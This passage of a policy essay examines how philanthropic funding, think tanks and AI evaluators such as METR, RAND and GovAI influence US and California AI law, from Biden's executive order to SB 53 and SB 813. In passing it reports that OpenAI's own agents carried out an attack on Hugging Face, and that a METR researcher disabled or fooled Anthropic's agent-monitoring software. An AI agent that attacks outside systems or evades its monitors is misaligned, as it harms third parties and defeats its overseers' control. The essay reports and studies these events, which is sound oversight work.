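Cotra had also published a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. She said she was not speaking for her employer or the other investigators, which separates her opinion from the joint findings. But the senators who invited her would still be hearing from someone who had both investigated the attack and published her opinion of it.

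METR's report has had little effect on law so far. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* said the chance of AI safety legislation before the November election may be remote, but reported that Senator Josh Hawley planned to investigate OpenAI over the attack. METR's report may matter more to debates about who should inspect AI companies. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* discussed it alongside SB 813, a California bill on licensing private auditors.

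### The accusation of a coordinated network

The Stanford Review alleges that effective altruists ran a premeditated campaign for a government slowdown of AI. It says the campaign used the Hugging Face attack, the employees' letter, the METR and Redwood report, and the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused the companies of gambling with people's lives.

Many of the ties The Stanford Review lists are a matter of record. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the employees' letter. METR now lists both Cotra and Greenblatt as staff. Cotra used to work at Coefficient Giving, and Greenblatt worked with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that Coefficient Giving funds. METR acknowledges grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which The Stanford Review also lists among the supporters of Redwood and Encode. The agreement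 between METR and Redwood is therefore between connected organisations.

The claim of premeditation goes well beyond those ties. The Stanford Review's best evidence concerns Coxon. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on a new account, and three people, including Encode's general counsel, reposted it within 15 minutes. The timing strongly suggests that Coxon arranged publicity in advance, as people who resign in protest often do, but it doesn't show that METR or Redwood wrote a report to prepare for his resignation.

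The order of events also fits opportunism better than a plan. OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack, and OpenAI commissioned the report and set its dates. The groups in the supposed network could respond to the attack but had no evident way to schedule it. The Stanford Review describes a plan but offers no messages arranging the report's release with campaigners and no donor's instructions about the report's conclusions, either of which would be evidence for it.

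Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* in 2026. The paper alleges a cycle in which companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming incidents, philanthropists subsidise journalists who cover the risks, and the resulting fear increases demand for evaluators. It calls METR "Anthropic's favored" evaluator and objects to the METR chief executive's support for open borders and to METR's work with RAND, a research organisation with large federal contracts.

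The chief executive's views on migration have no bearing on whether METR measured a model correctly. The cycle is a more serious objection because people who share donors, friends and a fear of advanced AI may act in the same direction without conspiring. Groups without those donors may struggle to be heard. Some investors also have ties to both the evaluators and the companies they evaluate. Tallinn, for example, was an early investor in Anthropic.

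METR says in its published policies that when it assesses a company, it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses any that remain. It also says there may be a place for more "advocacy-shaped" communication, but that it generally puts accuracy first, even when that reduces its influence. These policies do more to address bias in a particular assessment than to address the concern that a small group of donors has chosen which assessments the public gets.

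### Results that went against METR's expectations

A defender of evaluations can answer that honest tests sometimes embarrass their funders. METR's best example is a randomised trial of experienced open-source developers in early 2025. The developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 per cent interval of 2 to 39 per cent.

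The finding that AI had slowed developers down was awkward for METR, which had recently reported rapid growth in AI time horizons. Many of its researchers believed that AI was advancing fast and that humanity was unprepared, and a donor with the same fears had paid for evidence that sceptics could use. METR considered presenting the result as "Developers Overestimate Speedup", which was the more statistically secure finding, since the developers had expected AI to help. It instead put the slowdown in the title of its main chart because it was confident the effect was real for those developers and thought hiding it would be misleading if its own worldview was wrong.

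METR is less forthright about the trial on its fundraising page, *Why donate?*, where it mentions only that developers overestimate the benefit of AI. METR had rejected that framing for the chart. On the same page, it advertises its time-horizon work as "central to forecasts" of when AI will transform the world. None of this is false, but potential donors get the version of the trial that fits better with the rest of METR's work.

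The follow-up weakly favoured METR's original expectations. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) estimates that ten developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more, so both intervals include no effect.

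METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those it surveyed said they had held back some tasks. If AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and saves nothing on the rest, the true average saving is 25 per cent. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the average saving on the remaining six is about 8 per cent. A lower pay rate may also have discouraged people from taking part. METR called its data very weak evidence for the size of any change and began to redesign the study, although it could have announced that the awkward 2025 result was out of date.

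METR has also disappointed people who might have hoped for a more alarming verdict. METR (2026) reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had treated a missing survey answer as a "no". But METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

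These cases are good evidence that METR will publish results inconvenient for its staff, its donors or the companies whose models it uses. They are weaker evidence about how it chooses its questions. METR ran the developer trial partly because programmers' productivity affects how fast AI might speed up its own development, which is one of the dangers METR exists to study.

### The evaluators' interest in being required

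METR has long wanted outside evaluators to have a formal role. In an earlier statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said they should have "formal arrangements and access commitments". Its staff have contributed to a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, after the attack, METR called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

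AI companies have begun to offer some of this voluntarily. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having third-party evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). METR is an obvious candidate. Earlier that year one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort.

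METR's interest is probably more in access and authority than in money. It takes no fees from the leading companies for evaluations, and Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement describing METR and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced" for the requests they already get from companies and governments. But a legal or customary role would help METR raise donations and recruit staff, and would give its judgement of a model more weight. METR would therefore have reason to favour such a role even if the public did not need it. Its argument may still be right, but legislators should look for support from people with less to gain.

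Some critics fear that embedded evaluators would have too little power over the companies that host them. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, readers complained that OpenAI had restricted the investigators to a fixed list of questions and could redact the result. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could decline to invite the investigators next time. Another replied that OpenAI had twice invited them back when the original two days proved too short. The Foundation for Freedom Online worries instead about evaluators' power over which systems companies may release. Both complaints could be true, because an evaluator could be too weak to contradict the company that lets it in and still have more influence over regulation than most citizens.

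How evaluators get paid affects both problems. Miles Brundage leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI companies. Like METR, it refuses the companies' money but accepts free use of their models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports his suggestions for funding audits on a larger scale, including pooled money from the industry and a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". Such a rule would stop a company from hiring the most lenient auditor and make the system less reliant on philanthropists. Somebody would still have to select the auditors. If a public body did, voters would have more say over it than over METR's donors.

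## RAND, the 2023 executive order and the policy brief

METR proposed an approach that governments later wrote into their own rules. RAND, which has advised the American government since the 1940s, had a more direct role. Its staff helped the White House prepare President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, so advice to the people drafting it can take effect quickly.

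### The gifts to RAND

RAND received two large gifts from Open Philanthropy in the year of the order. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* lists $5.5 million in April 2023, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists $10.5 million that October. The second gift probably came too late to pay for much work on the order. At least four later gifts brought the total to $32 million.

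Open Philanthropy let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who had moved there from the White House in 2022, decide how to spend all of this money. He put the 2023 gifts towards a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for the study of China, and a fund for research that policymakers could use. Open Philanthropy said it made the April gift because it admired Matheny's earlier work and believed RAND could use the money "to great impact".

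These gifts look like research funding if the test is the funder's control, since the donor chose neither the studies nor their conclusions. But Open Philanthropy did choose Matheny, whose views were public, so it had no need to direct his work. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI* quotes a 2017 speech in which he told effective altruists that even "fairly junior positions" in government carried great influence. He also recommended working at think tanks and government contractors as another way to have influence.

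### From six recommendations to an order

Politico reported on RAND's role in December 2023. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised the story in a September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to his summary, a senior information scientist and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked mainly on section 4, which dealt with AI safety and security.

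The scientist was apparently Jeff Alstott, who held that title and had previously worked on technology policy at the White House. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), he gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations on 19 September, less than six weeks before Biden signed the order. Cruz claimed that the order "captures all six", but its published text only partly supports that claim.

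| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Make owners of very large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who uses them | Required reports of large clusters; proposed checks only on foreign customers of American cloud companies |
| Require security measures for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Required developers above 10²⁶ operations to report their security measures |
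| Require independent assessments, after which unsafe models could be held back | Required developers to report the results of their safety tests, with no power to hold a model back |
| Create a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Created no general safe harbour |
| Make sellers of synthetic DNA check their customers | Put customer checks into a framework for suppliers to federally funded researchers |
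| Screen DNA orders above a set length for dangerous sequences | Put screening into the same framework, without setting a length |

The order therefore covered the subjects of five recommendations but generally used weaker measures, often a duty to report instead of a duty to act. The closest match is the threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used to train a model, which Alstott described as several times more than any existing system had needed. Such a specific number is better evidence of a connection than a shared concern about security.

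Even so, the match does not show whether the idea went from RAND to the White House or the other way. Dated drafts would settle that. Alstott had recently worked with White House officials and may have been giving the Senate a figure they already favoured. The White House also had other material to draw on, including promises that seven leading AI companies made to it in July 2023 to test models before release and share information about risks. Some order on AI was likely even without RAND, and RAND's most plausible contribution was to the details of section 4.

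### What RAND said and what Congress asked

According to Cruz's letter, Matheny acknowledged RAND's help with the order a few days before Biden signed it. In Politico's story, a RAND spokesperson described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Another statement, to Fox News in 2025, said that Matheny himself had "no role" but that RAND's researchers had supplied "technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked for it. The statements are compatible if Matheny left the work to his staff, but they don't show how much of the order's wording RAND wrote.

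RAND stresses that officials requested its help, which is a reasonable defence up to a point. It runs four research centres for the federal government, so officials who want technical help with an order have good reason to ask it. But they also rely on whoever has an answer ready, and donors can affect who that is. The lobbyists Hall and Deardorff describe also supply drafts to willing allies.

The first questions from Congress concerned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal technical standards agency where the Biden administration had put the new AI Safety Institute. On 14 December 2023, three Republicans and three Democrats from the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director about the AI Safety Institute. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) presents their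 letter as a call for care over which research the institute funded. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) linked the letter to worry about how work from groups such as RAND might influence NIST. The concern is hard to dismiss as partisan because the signatories included the committee's leading members from both parties.

Cruz's letter the following September was more hostile. He asked RAND to explain its part in drafting the order, name everyone who had worked on it, and list its federal grants and contracts on AI or misinformation. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) also reports a request for a list of meetings. These were sensible requests for a legislator to make, but Cruz made them part of a much larger accusation, that the Biden administration was regulating AI to censor Americans.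 None of Alstott's six recommendations concerns what people may say.

Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, when its money came mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He described Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, but by Anthropic's account Matheny had left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic was a real conflict of interest worth asking about. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he moved that stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025.

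### Fifteen months in force

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and just under fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later he signed another order directing agencies to review what they had done under Biden's. In an April 2024 paper that Cruz quotes, RAND researchers had warned that a new president could overturn Biden's order and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent.

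Revoking the order reduces the political effect of RAND's work but does not eliminate it. While the order was in force, officials wrote guidance and companies prepared for its requirements. After the revocation, California used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 53 to define the models the law covers. Other ideas have returned in a different form. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* describes an order Trump signed in June 2026, under which companies can voluntarily give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. Many people had called for testing before release by then, so it would be rash to credit RAND with that order.

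RAND has adapted to the new government. Its spokesperson told Fox News that much of its analysis now addresses parts of Trump's AI Action Plan, such as secure data centres and energy for AI. An organisation that works for whoever is in office is somewhat protected from becoming a tool of one donor, but it may also find it hard to tell a government that its whole approach is wrong.

### Four kinds of policy brief

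RAND drafted privately for the White House, but think tanks mostly address governments through published briefs, reports and testimony. Some of these leave much more of the decision to the reader than others.

Some reports summarise evidence without recommending policy. One is the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, on the risks of general-purpose AI, first published in full in January 2025. Private money had a small part even in this report, which cites data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) names Epoch as a grantee and mentions the citation as a sign of success.

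A second kind adds a range of options. One example is the April 2024 RAND paper on false information made with AI, in which Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra warned about revocation. According to Cruz's letter, the paper listed several things Congress could do, including setting requirements for how AI platforms moderate content or making developers liable for what their systems produce. Cruz is a hostile reader, but the passages he quotes suggest that the choice was mainly between forms of regulation. A legislator who thought existing law was adequate would have found less in the paper to use.

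The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting with a similar limit. Two members of Congress and experts from RAND and elsewhere discussed "no-regrets" actions the government could take on advanced AI, meaning roughly steps that would be worthwhile however the technology developed. This is a useful way to sort proposals when forecasts disagree, but it still favours some policies over others, because a step that a national security expert considers "no-regrets" may look expensive to a small company that must comply with it.

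Alstott's testimony is of a third kind, which recommends a course of action without backing a particular bill. In three pages he told senators what the government should require, of whom, and above what threshold. He also assured them that oversight would not come "at the cost of U.S. innovation", a contested claim for which he gave no evidence in the testimony.

The fourth kind supports a named measure. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed, published its own draft bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, with a short summary of the arguments for it. The bill, which nobody had introduced in Congress, would have created a federal agency to issue permits for the most dangerous systems.

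A think tank's name can lend a recommendation more authority than the think tank has given it. Alstott's testimony includes a note that the opinions are his alone and that the testimony is not a research publication, so it did not have to pass the quality checks that RAND says it applies to its research. Allen, in *Advanced Technology*, told the same hearing that his employer, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, takes no policy positions and that he spoke for himself. Both disclaimers are honest, but senators may forget them, and they invite such witnesses partly because of where they work.

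### Pielke's honest broker

The political scientist Roger Pielke gave the best-known account of these differences in *The Honest Broker* (2007). An expert acting as an issue advocate tries to narrow a decision-maker's choices, ideally to one, while an honest broker of policy alternatives tries to widen them, or at least clarify them, and lets the decision-maker choose. Pielke also described experts who only publish findings and experts who answer officials' factual questions.

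Suppose a senator wants to stop terrorists from using AI to make a biological weapon. An issue advocate tells her to license AI developers. An honest broker tells her that she could license developers, make them liable for damage, screen DNA orders, fund vaccines, or wait for better evidence. The broker also explains what each option would cost and whom it would burden. She may choose licensing either way, but the honest broker lets her compare it with the alternatives first.

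Pielke considered advocacy a normal part of democracy, but he warned against what he called stealth issue advocacy, in which an expert claims to be reporting scientific findings while working for a particular policy. Opponents of the policy then attack the science, and the public finds it harder to tell a factual disagreement from a conflict of values. Disagreement over how much AI risk to accept in return for faster progress is partly a conflict of values, which no evaluation can resolve.

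Pielke's distinction differs from the legal one. A balanced study that ends by endorsing a bill can be exempt research for tax purposes, but it narrows the choices, so it is issue advocacy in Pielke's sense. A fact sheet that lists only the dangers of AI and mentions no legislation is not lobbying, but it may well be stealth advocacy. By Pielke's standard, Alstott's testimony was open advocacy on most points, because Alstott said plainly that he was proposing actions.

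One part of the testimony is harder to classify. Alstott told senators, as fact, that AI models could already help people plan and carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. Four months later, RAND published a red-team study in which groups planned such attacks, some with the help of language models and some with only the internet. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable their plans were. The study tested only the models of 2023, and failing to find a difference does not prove that there was none. But a senator who had relied on the testimony would have wanted to know the result.

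The same study also counts in RAND's favour. RAND had taken $16 million from a donor worried about AI catastrophe and recommended rules to prevent one, then published a result that opponents of those rules could quote. An organisation with a fixed conclusion would have had reason not to publish it.

### Company donations and regulatory comments

One awkward study is not enough to show how funding affects think tanks in general. The best evidence on a related question concerns companies. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), the economists Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini, Raymond Fisman and colleagues examined comments on proposed US federal regulations from 2003 to 2016. Anyone may comment on a proposed rule, and the agency normally has to respond to the main points before issuing a final version. The economists matched comments from large companies and nonprofits with records of grants from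 the companies' charitable foundations.

They found that shortly after a company gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments were also closer in content to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. And when a company's recent grantees had commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final version was closer to the company's own comments.

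Shared views alone would not explain the timing in the first pattern. If a bank and a housing charity always agreed about mortgage rules, that would explain why they comment on the same ones, but not why the charity does so more often just after a donation. The third pattern is weaker evidence of cause, because a company may ask its grantees to comment on the rules where it already expects the agency to listen.

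The donations might lead a nonprofit to change its position to please the donor, or they might let a group that already agreed with the company spend time on a comment it would otherwise have skipped. The second involves no dishonesty. In both cases, though, an official who does not know about the donation hears what seem to be two independent voices, when the nonprofit's is arguably only partly independent.

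Philanthropists who fund AI safety may differ from these companies. A company has a financial interest in specific rules, and its charitable giving can closely follow that interest. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), four of the same economists found that corporate foundations gave more in a congressional district once its representative joined a committee that mattered to the company. They estimated that 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, a sum about two and a half times what the companies' political action committees gave. Open Philanthropy said it aimed to reduce a danger to everyone. It also published its grants to RAND, whereas the economists describe company donations as hard to trace.

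Other differences support the opposite conclusion. A charity that gets a small cheque from a bank can risk annoying the bank, but a think tank that gets most of its budget from a single foundation may not survive a disagreement with it. A foundation that makes grants specifically to affect AI policy is also likely to choose recipients for their views more carefully than a company that sponsors a food bank. The Washington Examiner fairly observes that a shared outlook does not show that a donor dictated it, since donors often back people who already agree with them. That answers the charge of corruption, but it does little to answer the objection that rich people's opinions get more of a hearing.

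A study like *Hall of Mirrors* would be possible for AI safety. Researchers could compare what grantees told agencies before and after a grant with what rejected applicants said over the same years. If the two groups' comments stayed equally far apart, the grants would have paid for more comments without changing their content. It would be harder to measure how close the comments came to the donor's position, because philanthropic foundations seldom file comments to use as a benchmark.

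### What the main funder says about funding sources

In its October 2025 appeal for more donors, Coefficient Giving said that money is less interchangeable in policy than in other causes, because a group's sources of funding affect its "positioning and influence". It explained that right-of-centre groups benefit from identifiably right-of-centre funders, and groups that work on European policy benefit from European funders. It added that some conservative groups might do useful work on AI policy but not suit Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

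This advice is practical and probably correct, but it is also an admission that evidence does not persuade officials by its quality alone. If it did, a sound brief on chip exports would persuade them equally whoever paid for it. Anyone who defends research funding on the ground that research works only through reasons has to account for a major funder's belief that the donor's name also matters.

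Many of Coefficient Giving's grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source. If a think tank will take no more than half its income from Good Ventures, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another from Good Ventures. This limit protects the think tank from depending on one donor. However, Coefficient Giving also advises more than 20 other donors on AI safety and recommends grants to them. Those donors make their own decisions, but a group with five funders may still have gained several of them through the same adviser. An official could not tell this from the list of donors.

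### Cruz's complaint against GovAI

On 21 November 2024, two months after his letter to RAND, Cruz asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit that studies AI policy, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). FARA allows people to do political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign government, organisation or person, but requires them to register with the Justice Department and disclose what they do.

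*Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) sets out Cruz's case against GovAI. GovAI had commented on federal policy, spoken at a Senate forum on AI, met policymakers in Washington, and co-hosted a San Francisco conference on safety frameworks with Britain's AI Safety Institute. NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of AI models cited GovAI several times. Most of GovAI's directors were foreign, and Cruz called its American branch a shell with a "virtual office".

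FARA counts an activity as political if someone intends it to "in any way influence" American officials or the public on a question of policy. That is much wider than the tax definition of lobbying, and it could cover even a brief with no recommendation if the author hoped to change policy. The law exempts purely academic and scientific work but not political activity, so the exemption gives limited protection to an institute that does both.

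Cruz's letter does not separate two theories of who the foreign principal was. If he meant that GovAI worked for the British government, a joint conference and research collaborations are thin evidence that the government directed or controlled it. He had a better argument if the principal was GovAI itself and the agents were its American branch and staff, since a foreign nonprofit can be a principal under the law. The letter also discusses GovAI's supposedly left-wing interest in unemployment and inequality, which has no bearing on whether anyone had to register.

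Open Philanthropy, an American funder, had given GovAI several grants, so the label "foreign" also reveals little about GovAI's funding. A voter worried about private wealth in AI policy would have learned more from a list of its donors than from where it was based.

Cruz asked the Justice Department for GovAI's registration papers and any correspondence about them by 12 December, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*. GovAI called itself "a strictly independent organisation" and said it knew of the request and would cooperate fully with the authorities if required (Coulter, 2024, *Senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence on AI policy*). There appears to be no public sign that the department opened an investigation or that GovAI registered. In February 2025 the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, told prosecutors to limit criminal FARA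 charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which made a criminal case against a policy institute very unlikely.

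## Four steps in California from model bill to law

The public learned from reporters that RAND had helped draft Biden's order. California's legislature is more open about who is behind a bill. An outside organisation that proposes a bill and works for its passage is called its sponsor, and the legislator who introduces it is called its author. Legislative staff name both in the analyses they publish before votes.

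Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, asked a group of experts for advice, and signed a milder one, SB 53, in 2025. In 2026 he also signed SB 813, on private organisations that check AI systems. Its central idea had appeared in academic papers years earlier, and a nonprofit called Fathom sponsored the bill. Someone who knew only about the first two bills might miss this combination and conclude that research had succeeded where advocacy failed.

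### SB 1047 and its sponsors

State senator Scott Wiener, who ran for Congress in 2026, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage.

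The bill had three sponsors. One was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research charity that had received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy. Another was Encode Justice, now called Encode AI, a youth-led group whose supporters, according to The Stanford Review, include the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The third, Economic Security California Action, belongs to a family of groups that Chris Hughes, another co-founder of Facebook, helped start.

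The Center for AI Safety shows how research funding can strengthen a lobbying campaign without paying for it. The charity published technical research and, in 2023, a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI that hundreds of AI scientists signed. This work made the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, well known, and he then became one of the leading advocates for SB 1047. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, and he gave up his stake after critics said the bill would bring the company business.

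OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading AI researchers, supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, and after Wiener made many of them, the company said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

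The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. That would be a reason to regulate more models, yet a year later he signed a law that kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and put its heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The weight of the bill's duties and the pressure from companies and his own party probably mattered more to him than the threshold.

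### The governor's experts

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three experts would help him develop rules for the most advanced models. They were Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li was hardly a neutral choice, since she had argued publicly against SB 1047 and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up, World Labs.

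The group reviewed published research on AI and looked at earlier cases, including tobacco companies that had kept evidence of harm from the public. It ran no experiments. It released a draft in March 2025, took comments and published its final report in June. The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders assess the risks, that the law protect whistleblowers and that companies report serious incidents. It took no position on any particular bill.

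All three leaders worked at institutions that accept private donations, but Newsom chose them and set their task. The report is therefore weak evidence of what a donor can achieve by funding research. It also met several of the conditions that Weiss thought rarely occur together. Newsom, who had the power to sign or veto a law, had asked a fairly specific question and was still deciding when he received the answer.

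### What survived in SB 53

Wiener started again in early 2025 with SB 53, which kept two parts of SB 1047, protections for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster. In July, a few weeks after the experts' final report, he added duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. This timing is the best evidence that the report changed the bill. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) also states that SB 53 "built on the recommendations" of Newsom's experts.

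| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | Experts' report (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Favoured disclosure of safety practices | Large developers must publish one |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | Not recommended | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not recommended | Not required |
| Outside assessment | Annual audit | Recommended | Not required |
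| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Recommended | Usually within 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Recommended | Yes |

The penalties also shrank. For a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $10 million, but only if the violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat of it. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation.

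SB 53 adopted three of the experts' four main recommendations and dropped outside assessment, which companies would have found the most intrusive. According to *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor any materials reasonably necessary. The attorney general would have received the results. If the experts' authority had been decisive, the final bill would probably have kept this requirement.

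### Did research succeed where advocacy failed?

There are at least three other explanations for why Newsom signed SB 53. The simplest is that it required much less. By 2025 most of the leading developers had already published safety frameworks of the kind METR had proposed, so requiring them to publish one added little burden. If the legislature had sent Newsom such a bill in 2024, he might well have signed it without any report.

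The advocates stayed involved alongside the researchers. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, joined by a newer group, the Secure AI Project. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, worked on SB 53 as Encode's general counsel. After SB 1047 failed, the advocates knew which provisions had lost them support, and experienced lobbyists would be expected to propose a weaker second bill.

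The companies' positions had also changed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before Newsom had decided whether to sign it. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, mainly asked Newsom to let companies meet the state's requirements by following similar federal or European rules. Trade associations still opposed the bill, but Newsom could now sign it without defying nearly the whole industry.

The report may have helped to cause some of these changes. It gave Wiener a reason to choose disclosure over stricter rules, and it gave Newsom a respectable way to sign a bill from Wiener after vetoing his earlier one. But the credit can't be divided neatly between researchers and advocates. Suppose such a law had an 80 per cent chance of passing in 2025 with both the report and the sponsors, 30 per cent with the sponsors alone, 10 per cent with the report alone and none with neither. Removing the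 report would lower the chance by 50 percentage points, and removing the sponsors would lower it by 70. Those reductions add up to more than 80 points because the report and the sponsors each made the other more useful.

Newsom has reason to prefer the account that credits his experts. When he convened another group in September 2026, he said he was doing "as we did with the creation of SB 53", according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*. A governor would rather say he followed the science than admit he compromised with an industry, though Newsom may have done both.

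SB 1047 may also have had effects after it died. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that in September Newsom ordered the new panel of experts to consider an emergency shut-off for advanced models, much like the one in the bill he had vetoed. AI agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, which probably explains the revival better than anything the bill's sponsors did in 2024. But the sponsors had made the idea familiar, as Kingdon's theory would predict. A study that measured the effect of their lobbying when the 2024 session ended would have found a complete failure.

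### Regulatory markets, from a paper to a sponsor

SB 813 draws on an older idea. In 2019 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI safety, an idea Hadfield had already developed for other industries. Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, was then advising OpenAI, where Clark was policy director. By the time they published a fuller version in 2023, Clark had co-founded Anthropic. The idea therefore came partly from people in the industry it would regulate.

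Hadfield and Clark thought that governments lacked the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and that companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. Under their scheme, a government would choose an outcome, such as a maximum rate of dangerous errors in medical advice from AI. It would then license private regulators, and every company in the market would have to hire one. The regulators would compete by finding cheaper or better ways to reach the outcome. Companies might hire whichever regulator was most lenient, so the government would check the results and withdraw licences from regulators that failed.

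Fathom promotes a very similar scheme, but calls the private bodies independent verification organisations. When it announced a Virginia measure, Fathom (2026) said the state would set safety goals and authorise a "marketplace" of expert bodies to devise technical criteria and check AI products against them. It presented this as an alternative to command-and-control regulation and industry self-policing, both of which Hadfield and Clark had criticised. Fathom credits no academic paper in the announcement, and private auditing is an old practice, but the two schemes are so alike that the resemblance is probably not a coincidence.

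The academic scheme requires every company to hire a private regulator, but Fathom made its version voluntary. A company that passes gets a seal of approval and some evidence to use if someone sues it. Companies would be much less likely to oppose this version, but it also lets a careless company stay out.

Californians could learn from the legislature's own analyses that Fathom was behind SB 813, but not who funded Fathom. Fathom calls itself an independent nonprofit but names no donors in its announcement, and American law does not generally require such organisations to publish their donors' names. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, wrote to the legislature in support of the bill, but the letter is not evidence that it gave Fathom a grant.

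### How the text of SB 813 changed

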